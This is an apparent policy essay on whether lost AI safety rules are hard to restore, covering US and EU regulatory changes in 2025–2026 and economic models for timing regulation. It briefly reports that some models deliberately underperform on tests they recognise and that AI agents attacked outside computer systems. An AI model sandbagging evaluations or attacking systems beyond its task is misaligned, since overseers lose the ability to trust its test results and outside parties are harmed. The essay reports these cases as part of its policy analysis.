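| Reports on large computing clusters | Mandatory | No published requirement | Not returned |
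| Safety tests | Developers had to report their own results | The government can test a model if its developer agrees | 15 for the new testing agreements, 16 for the June order |
| Incident reports | None | Declared mandatory, with no stated penalty | 20 (new) |
| Outside audits | None | Voluntary | 20 for the promise, 23 for the deadline to hire an auditor (new) |
| Power to hold back a model | None | Export controls, applied for 18 days in June 2026 | 16 (new) |

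No published measure restores the duty to tell the government about a large training run that is planned or under way, so officials may learn of a dangerous model only once it exists. In other respects, the newer measures go beyond anything in Biden's order. As in banking and aviation, the protection that returned differs from the one the government removed.

The new measures have no statute of their own, so a president can drop them as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's order, and the companies can drop their promises without breaking a law. The government has not said what would happen to a company that hid an incident.

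The criteria are also missing. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, the administration reportedly finished its framework for early access in August but had still not published it in mid-October. Under the 2023 order, a developer could tell from its own computing records whether the duties applied. That computing threshold was crude. Fine-tuning and other late stages of training can change what a model can do without pushing it over the limit, as an article in Tech Policy Press points out. A classified test of hacking ability may well identify dangerous models more accurately. But if the criteria are secret, a developer can't easily tell whether its rivals face the same demands, which probably weakens mutual support.

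### Why the administration changed course

Fear of AI-assisted cyberattacks came first. The White House began meeting with companies about an order shortly after Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do, and the June order deals almost entirely with hacking. The export controls also followed a report about hacking ability.

Incidents mattered more in the autumn. The accord came after OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems, and the reporting duty came one day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications. Neither incident seems to have done great harm. In the historical cases, Congress passed major laws only after a visible disaster, whereas here smaller scares were enough to prompt action, although the resulting measures were much weaker.

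Public opinion was moving too. In May, after Trump shelved the 90-day draft, Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Fortune (2026) that opinion was "solidifying on both the left and the right." Trump held the September meeting partly to address Americans' fears about AI. In a November exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. But the poll question covered both subjects together, so some of these voters may have been angry about a nearby data center and had no opinion on pre-release tests.

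### Executives who missed the old rules

By late June, some companies that had welcomed the end of Biden's order had regrets. Executives at frontier AI companies told Politico that Trump's case-by-case oversight was more damaging than anything Biden had proposed (Constantin 2026, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*). Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that represents some leading AI companies, saw a "real need for a formal process" and didn't want companies to depend on one-off licenses.

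Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration, called the new system "opaque, almost vibes-based." He also said that officials who dismissed the risks had hired none of the experts needed to judge a model, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). The Center still existed, but the administration apparently had too few people ready to do the work when it wanted them. This suggests that a rule can be hard to restore even when the agency survives.

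Fernandez and Rodrik's theory predicts something like the executives' change of heart, since people who have lived under a rule know roughly how much it burdens them. But we shouldn't read too much into it, because in May technology executives had helped get the review cut from 90 days to 30. In June they wanted predictability, which a lenient rule can provide as well as a strict one. Their regrets didn't bring back the reporting duties, and some of them were afraid to press the White House for answers in case it responded with more export controls.

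### Congress and the states after November 2026

In the November 3 elections, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats promised many investigations of technology companies but had not decided how to legislate on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House in January, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' Senate leader, has not said whether he supports a joint committee with the House.

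Even a united party would struggle to pass a federal safety rule. The Democrats are four votes short of the 60 needed in the Senate. Trump could also veto any bill that passed, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if all of them vote. Until January 2029, a statute needs either Trump's consent or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

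States can act sooner. Democrats will hold 30 governorships. They also gained full control of six more state governments and the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. California's 2025 statute already requires large frontier developers to report serious safety incidents and lets the state seek up to $1 million for a violation, while the federal task force has named no penalty. In December 2025, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal state laws, but lawsuits might weaken some of them.

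### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act sets heavy requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include those used in hiring, lending and policing and those built into products such as medical devices. Providers must manage risks, keep records and make sure that people can oversee the system. The first of these requirements were due to apply on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards companies need for compliance weren't ready and because it wanted simpler rules to help European companies compete. Under the new timetable, the requirements begin in December 2027 for uses such as hiring, 16 months later than planned, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, a year later than planned.

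The Commission also withdrew a 2022 proposal that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. It announced the withdrawal in February 2025, saying that it foresaw no agreement among legislators. The proposal had never become law, so withdrawing it did not relax an existing rule. A revised product liability directive may provide some of the same protection, because it treats software as a product. Member states must put that directive into national law by December 9, 2026.

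While the delay lasts, a postponed rule has much the same practical effect as a revoked one, because no provider has to comply. But a revoked order stays revoked until a president signs another, whereas the postponed duties take effect on the new date unless their opponents get the EU to change the law again.

Postponed AI rules might be postponed again. The EU delayed its law against products linked to deforestation by a year in 2024 and another year in 2025. A delay also gives companies that would rather not comply more time to lobby, and it puts those that prepared early at a disadvantage, because they paid for compliance teams before they had to.

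Part of the loss is also permanent. The AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly or public authorities are meant to use them. Postponing the start by 16 months therefore lets another 16 months' worth of systems avoid those duties, some of them for good.

The current dispute is over whether to enforce the rest of the Act in full. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their providers a year later. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the Act's main duties. Civil rights groups called the Commission's November 2025 proposal a historic rollback of digital rights. American officials have added pressure by treating EU digital rules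 as unfair burdens on American companies. If the Commission rarely uses its power to fine, the duties on general-purpose models could lose their effect without any change to the text.

### Does giving up rules help to win a race?

The Trump administration argues for lighter rules partly on security grounds. In its fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House says that the best and safest technology must reach its users quickly to defeat threats. On this view, a long review would leave hospitals and utilities waiting for tools they need to fix their software. The administration also argues that American companies lead the world because government has left them alone, and that differing state laws would make compliance inconsistent and costly. Trump describes the contest with China as having a winner,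 a loser and no second place, so in his view falling behind would be worse than most of the harms a rule might prevent.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that shedding rules to win such a race defeats its own purpose. Abiri disputes that deregulation brings a lasting lead, faster innovation or greater security. The gap between the best American and Chinese models on one measure of performance shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country that gives up safety for speed gets only a brief advantage. On innovation, Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can create markets, as environmental standards helped to do for electric cars. Abiri expects deregulation to weaken security, because unregulated AI would make propaganda tools and biological weapons easier to obtain, and could eventually produce systems that nobody controls. If every country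 sheds rules to win the race, they all end up less safe.

The events of 2026 support the second point best. The government had no settled rule when it became alarmed, so it used export controls, and customers lost two products for weeks. Abiri's first point seems weaker. The Center for American Progress, which favors regulation, wrote in 2026 that the leading American labs had "a clear lead." Even a lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI keeps speeding up its own development. But revoking Biden's order probably contributed little to that lead, because the order required reports but no delays, and the largest developers were already running the tests.

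The United States and China could ease the pressure on each other by acting together, but their talks have so far produced little, and nothing that limits what a developer may train or release. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. A few days later, Trump said, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," Rugaber and colleagues report. After another meeting in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included this commitment.

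### Applying the test

The test for hysteresis requires competitive pressure to fall back to its earlier level, and in the United States it hasn't. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure, and Trump talks about China much as he did when he revoked the order. The perceived danger changed instead, so the American case mostly belongs with those where conditions never returned to their earlier state and something else brought part of the protection back.

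One comparison hints that restoring a rule may take more danger than adopting it did. In 2023, the government imposed mandatory reports when the dangers were largely hypothetical. In 2026, after Mythos and several incidents, it mostly asked for voluntary cooperation. But the two policies came from presidents who disagree about regulation. Trump removed Biden's rule while it was in force, so the danger he saw in January 2025 was not enough for him to keep it. A single threshold for Trump, somewhere between that level of danger and the level he saw in mid-2026, would explain the same events without hysteresis.

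The American and European cases fit the idea that rules with a firmer legal basis are harder to undo. The president ended the American order with one signature, while the EU had to pass legislation just to delay part of its Act. But these are only two governments, and they differ in many ways besides the legal form of their rules.

Less than two years have passed since the revocation, with no change of president. The alarm that brought some measures back is still fresh, and outsiders can't see how many developers give the government early access, or on what terms. There will be more to learn if the alarm fades while the race continues, and companies either keep up the audits and incident reports or let them lapse. In Europe, it will be clear in December 2027 whether the postponed duties take effect. The earliest certain change of US president is in January 2029.

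## Models of when to regulate AI

If a lost safety rule is hard to restore, governments have a reason to adopt rules early and defend them. But they know least about a technology when it is new, so their earliest rules are the most likely to be wrong. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples is a British royal commission in the early 1900s that thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they raised from unpaved roads.

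The dilemma is sharper for AI because the technology changes much faster than legislatures do. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

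Hysteresis concerns rules that become hard to restore, which is a different problem from Collingridge's, that technologies become hard to change. A government could face either problem without the other. Collingridge advised favoring reversible decisions, and economists have worked out when doing so is worthwhile.

### Waiting to deploy or waiting to regulate

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to build on a wild area when nobody could later restore it. They showed that if people expect to learn more about the costs and benefits, they should be less willing to build now, even if they don't mind risk. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value".

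Suppose an AI system would bring benefits of 10 this year and 10 next year, but there is a 20% chance that it will also do 70 of harm next year. If nobody can withdraw the system after its launch, launching now is worth

10 + 10 − 0.2 × 70 = 6

on average. Waiting a year to find out whether the system is harmful is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so waiting is better even though an immediate launch would be worthwhile on average. But if the developer could withdraw the system before it did any harm, launching now would be worth 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 18, and waiting would be a mistake.

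The same reasoning can favor waiting to regulate. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck apply it to companies' sunk costs, as Dixit does in his model of entry and exit. A safety rule has sunk costs too, such as the money companies spend on compliance systems. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) describes earlier research that weighs such sunk costs against the "sunk benefits" of preventing damage. Option value is therefore a reason to delay whichever act is harder to undo. Releasing a model's weights is harder to undo than almost any rule. But a company can switch off a chatbot feature in an afternoon, while repealing a statute may take years.

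The best time to act also depends on how fast people learn. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds in a climate example that waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but that acting early is better if they learn slowly and a tipping point may be near.

A government that waits to regulate must be able to regulate later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, cites a warning that delaying a decision counts as an option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later and limited losses in the meantime. Neither condition is certain to hold for AI regulation. The option to regulate later is worth less than it appears if developers become rich enough to block a rule, or if the public comes to depend on products the rule would restrict.

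### What economic models of AI conclude

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but may turn out to be disastrous. Each sector chooses between the old technology and the new one. If a disaster occurs, it damages every sector that uses the new technology, and some of them can't switch back. Nobody knows whether there will be a disaster, but people grow more confident the longer they go without one. If μ is the probability they give to a future disaster, and λ is the rate at which it would arrive if it is coming at all, then

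dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In the numerical example, μ starts at 20% and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. If a disaster struck, half the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back, and the yearly damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. On these assumptions, all sectors should be using the new technology only after about 40 years. The model's equations imply that even the safest sectors should wait about 18 years.

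In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, if a new technology improves by 3.8% a year, the safest sectors should start using it after about 9 years and the riskiest after almost 60. Waiting makes sense because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because fast growth later makes up for much of what people lose in the meantime. Companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on this by barring it from the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

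These waits depend on rough assumptions, including that the new technology is initially no better than the old one and that people learn about its danger equally quickly whether or not anyone uses it. Under the first assumption, if the waits are counted from ChatGPT's release in 2022, no sector should be using generative AI yet. The results also reverse if damages are small, in which case faster progress justifies faster adoption.

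In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) summarize research by Joshua Gans that drops this last assumption. If people learn about AI's harms by using it, and can stop using it, what they learn can justify spreading it faster. Gans therefore differs from Acemoglu and Lensman largely on facts. For example, a company may learn only from its customers that a product gives bad medical advice, but it can test in a laboratory whether a model helps to make a pathogen.

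In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a developer can test its system on a limited number of users before releasing it to everyone. Larger tests are more likely to reveal any harm. Developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, and the regulator can't observe what they believe, so it can't set a tax that makes them test enough. Under the best policy, the regulator first either permits release or requires a limited test. After a test, it decides whether the developer may release the system or must withdraw it.

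In an earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was sufficient alone, and recommended combining tests with liability for harm. The change shows how much such results depend on details. The two-stage policy also needs a regulator willing to refuse permission after the test.

(The limited test is often called a sandbox, but the SANDBOX Act, a bill in Congress, would let companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* argues that it would permit broad deregulation.)

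*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that people learn about both by using it and by waiting. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up the technology, and it can never scale back down. The regulator knows that the company is more willing to take risks than society is, but not how much more, or what the company has learned. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator can guarantee the best result by capping the scale in each period at the level it would choose if it ran the project itself, and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. If the company stays below the cap, it has probably learned something worrying, and society benefits from its caution.

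They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the cap is the only policy that has this guarantee and that the regulator will never later want to replace. This is attractive in a safety rule because nobody has to force the regulator to keep it. But the regulator in the model cares only about society's welfare and has no elections to win or foreign rivals, which are the usual reasons for relaxing AI rules.

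### How likely must the danger be?

The choice between acting early and waiting depends on what each mistake costs. Let q be the chance that a rule proves necessary, R the extra loss from adopting it late, and B the loss from having adopted it needlessly. The average loss is (1 − q)B from early adoption and qR from waiting, so early adoption is better when

q > B/(B + R)

The numbers in the table are illustrative.

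| Assumption | B | R | Adopt early if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes are easy to correct | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Only a missing rule is hard to restore | 1 | 5 | 1/6 |
| Both mistakes are hard to correct | 5 | 5 | 1/2 |
| Only a bad rule is hard to repeal | 5 | 1 | 5/6 |

Hysteresis raises R, but a bad rule may be just as hard to remove, which raises B. The case for acting early therefore depends on the difference between B and R, not on hysteresis alone. For statutes, that difference may be small. In the referendums Zach Freitas-Groff studied, both adopted and rejected policies tended to persist.

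For other rules, B and R may differ a great deal. If a duty to report large training runs proves pointless, officials can stop collecting the reports, and the companies will have lost some staff time. But officials may learn of a dangerous model too late if the duty was needed and didn't exist. A mistaken ban on a whole class of AI systems could do far more harm than a pointless reporting duty, because people would lose any benefits those systems might have brought.

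R also includes the harm that occurs before a late rule takes effect. If R could be 1,000 times as large as B, early adoption is better even when the rule has only a 0.1% chance of being needed. This argument can justify almost any precaution, so it matters whether the rule would prevent the harm. A rule that prevents only a tenth of the harm should count only a tenth of R.

Good warning signs strengthen the case for waiting. Suppose B is 1 and R is 5, and a government that waits has an 80% chance of seeing the danger in time to adopt the rule without extra loss. The expected loss from waiting when the rule is needed then falls from 5 to 1, and the threshold for early adoption rises from 1/6 to 1/2.

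### The case against early rules

Early rules often regulate the wrong thing. In 1865, Britain's Parliament limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk ahead of them. Parliament was thinking of heavy steam engines, but the law also applied to the first motor cars until 1896. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act barely addressed general-purpose models, and legislators had to add rules for them after ChatGPT appeared. In *Regulating AI*, Pethokoukis and Howell (2024) describe the debate over AI policy as a guessing game on all sides.

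People harmed by a bad early rule may never find out, since patients don't know about treatments that were never developed. Companies that were never founded can't lobby for repeal. Because of the upward ratchet, a government can't count on being able to correct its mistakes. Rules that differ between places add to the harm. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues from experience with other digital technologies that a patchwork of rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating.

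Rules that delay AI products may also delay the knowledge needed to write good rules. Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who takes the risks seriously but believes the only way to address them is to release products and learn.

People who want strong safety rules also have reasons to worry about acting too early. A weak rule can displace safety work that companies were already doing. A strict rule adopted before the public sees the need for it may provoke a backlash, and Congress may then repeal it, as it did the penalty for states without motorcycle helmet laws. If lost rules are hard to restore, adopting a rule that is likely to be repealed could be worse than waiting until it has enough support to last.

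These objections are strong against bans and detailed technical requirements, which depend on knowing what the danger is. They are weaker against requirements to file reports, disclose incidents and admit inspectors, which do less harm if they prove unnecessary and help a government learn what to regulate. Opponents could reply that agencies rarely stop at collecting reports. But waiting is also risky if the first clear evidence of danger is an irreversible harm.

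### Waiting for a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) argues that rapid international progress may be possible only after an AI crisis. The United States has little reason to accept limits on its own industry, and China won't let outsiders inspect its companies' models. A crisis could make inaction worse for both countries than agreement. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Basel III standards for banks.

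In the compliance model, waiting for a crisis means relying on public alarm to push enforcement above the restoring threshold. But the crisis might kill a great many people or be impossible to recover from. It might instead be too mild to change anything, like the American bank failures of 2023, or alarm might fade before governments agree. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves warn that crises don't reliably produce good rules. They don't want a crisis, but they advise preparing for one because responses to past crises worked best when institutions and expertise already existed. They recommend drafting treaties in advance, agreeing which risks are unacceptable, and giving national AI safety institutes emergency powers.

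Most of this preparation is worthwhile even if no crisis comes, and it lowers R by making a late rule faster to adopt. It does require some early action, because a government that waits for the crisis before hiring experts will have the same difficulty the Trump administration had in mid-2026.

### Rules that start at a capability threshold

Legislators can also pass a rule in advance that applies only once a model reaches a given capability. While no model is near that capability, the rule requires little of developers, so it should be easier to pass. When a model reaches it, the government has to keep an existing rule rather than introduce a new one, and needs only enough enforcement to stay above the holding threshold.

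But opponents can also use the trigger to predict when the rule will start to hurt, and try to have it repealed just before then. Anthropic removed its promise to pause before it had seriously constrained the company. Anthropic's experience also shows that capability thresholds are hard to measure, and that a developer that judges its own models has a reason to conclude that they fall below the thresholds. Models may also distort the results, since research has shown that some can deliberately underperform on tests they recognize.

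The amount of computing used to train a model is much easier to measure than the model's capability, but a threshold based on it becomes outdated. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use an estimate that better algorithms make a given amount of computing about 2.8 times as effective each year. At that rate, in a little over two years, developers could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today using only 10²⁵, and the new model would escape a rule that applied above 10²⁶. Gundlach and colleagues also argue that cheaply trained models will eventually come close to the best ones, though they are unsure whether this holds for models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but the rule would then reach more and more small developers.

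### Expiry dates and automatic renewal

A sunset clause reduces the loss from a needless rule, but the legislature may not renew a needed one. Suppose the loss is 5 for a needless permanent rule, 1 for a needless rule with an expiry date, and 5 for being without a needed rule. If a needed rule has a 50% chance of not being renewed, the average losses are as follows.

| Chance that the rule is needed | Wait | Adopt a permanent rule | Adopt a rule that expires |
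|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 40% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

With these numbers, an expiry date works best when the government is quite unsure whether it needs the rule, and is a poor choice when the danger is fairly clear. An expiring rule also loses much of the protection that hysteresis gives to existing rules, because each renewal needs roughly as much support as a new law. In 1994, Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The ban expired in 2004, and attempts to bring it back have failed. But expiry dates don't always end a law. Congress set many of the surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 to expire in 2005, then made most of them permanent.

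With automatic renewal, a law continues after each scheduled review unless the legislature votes to end it. Supporters then only have to defeat that vote, but a bad rule may survive because nobody bothers to remove it. A single law could set expiry dates for technical requirements that will soon be outdated and automatically renew the regulator's basic powers to inspect and collect information.

### Buffers that tighten when progress speeds up

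Under the Basel III standards, regulators can make banks hold more capital when lending grows unusually fast. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a similar system for AI models that companies use internally. When capabilities advance quickly, developers would have to test more, isolate their models more strictly and deploy them more slowly. The requirements would relax when progress slowed.

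Three measures determine how strict the requirements are. The first estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

training computation × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are each measured as a fraction of the highest level in the industry. If a company connected a model to five times as many systems and users, the model's damage score would rise fivefold. The second measure counts hours of expert testing, adjusted for the testers' independence and access. A thousand hours by independent testers might count in full if they could examine the model's internals, but as only 200 if they could only send it questions. The third measures how consistently the model behaves safely when people try to provoke it. An index of how fast damage scores are rising across the industry would indicate when to tighten the requirements, and a dangerous test result could lead to tightening them immediately.

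In the compliance model, this design raises enforcement as competitive pressure rises, keeping it above the holding threshold. The regulator who reacted too late in that model had no such mechanism. But Mehta proposes to start with a voluntary pilot, which companies could leave when it mattered most. Because autonomy and reach are measured relative to the industry's leaders, the scores could also miss a danger that grows everywhere at once. If every model became twice as autonomous, none of these scores would change. The index partly makes up for this by including test results and benchmarks.

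Politics may be a bigger obstacle, because financial regulators have tended to loosen rules during booms, when a buffer should be tightening. Mehta would let officials make the final decision but require them to respond to the index in public. If safety rules show hysteresis, each relaxation in a calm period also creates a risk that the next tightening won't happen.

### Rules that bind all developers at once

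When a rule applies to every developer from the same day, no developer has to comply before its rivals. The rule moves the share of developers that comply past the tipping point in one step, and it reduces competitive pressure because rivals face the same delay. Scientific American reports that Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism of this kind to slow or pause AI development. Anthropic said the leading companies would all have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic's suggestion was a genuine call to slow down.

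Without that proof, each company may suspect the others of cheating and resume work first. An American law would solve part of the problem, since courts could enforce it, but it wouldn't bind companies in China. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a bill that could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI.

Congress also has to decide whether a federal law should override state laws. Londono wants a single national standard that overrides them. Mowshowitz quotes the opposing view from Amodei, who thinks federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. Amodei also thinks companies that obey the federal law should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A single standard would be cheaper to follow, but if Congress later weakened it, there would be no state rules to fall back on. A bipartisan draft from June would override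 state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This would limit the damage if the federal rules turn out to be weak, unless Congress keeps extending the period.

### A waiting period of 60 to 90 days

Amodei's November essay outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside tests and audits, evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a broader power to pace development. The government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen that wait considerably.

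The proposal resembles the adjustable cap in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model if the agency responds to evidence. It matters for hysteresis mainly because it gives regulators time to raise enforcement before conditions pass the holding threshold. It also reduces what a developer gains by finishing a model a few weeks before its rivals. Companies can use the time too. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems while it delayed training.

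The wait may be too short to achieve much. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much waiting after each new AI model would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They estimate a total delay of about four months for a 60-day wait and 37 days for the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted. The effect is small because researchers continue working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China.

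Companies might also avoid the wait by improving their models in steps too small to count as significant. Lifland generously assumes, in estimating the proposal's effect, that the wait applies to every step. Congress may also not adopt the proposal. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. The Straits Times sees Anthropic's choice of 14 days over 60 as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. An agency that could lengthen the wait would face the same pressure to keep it short.
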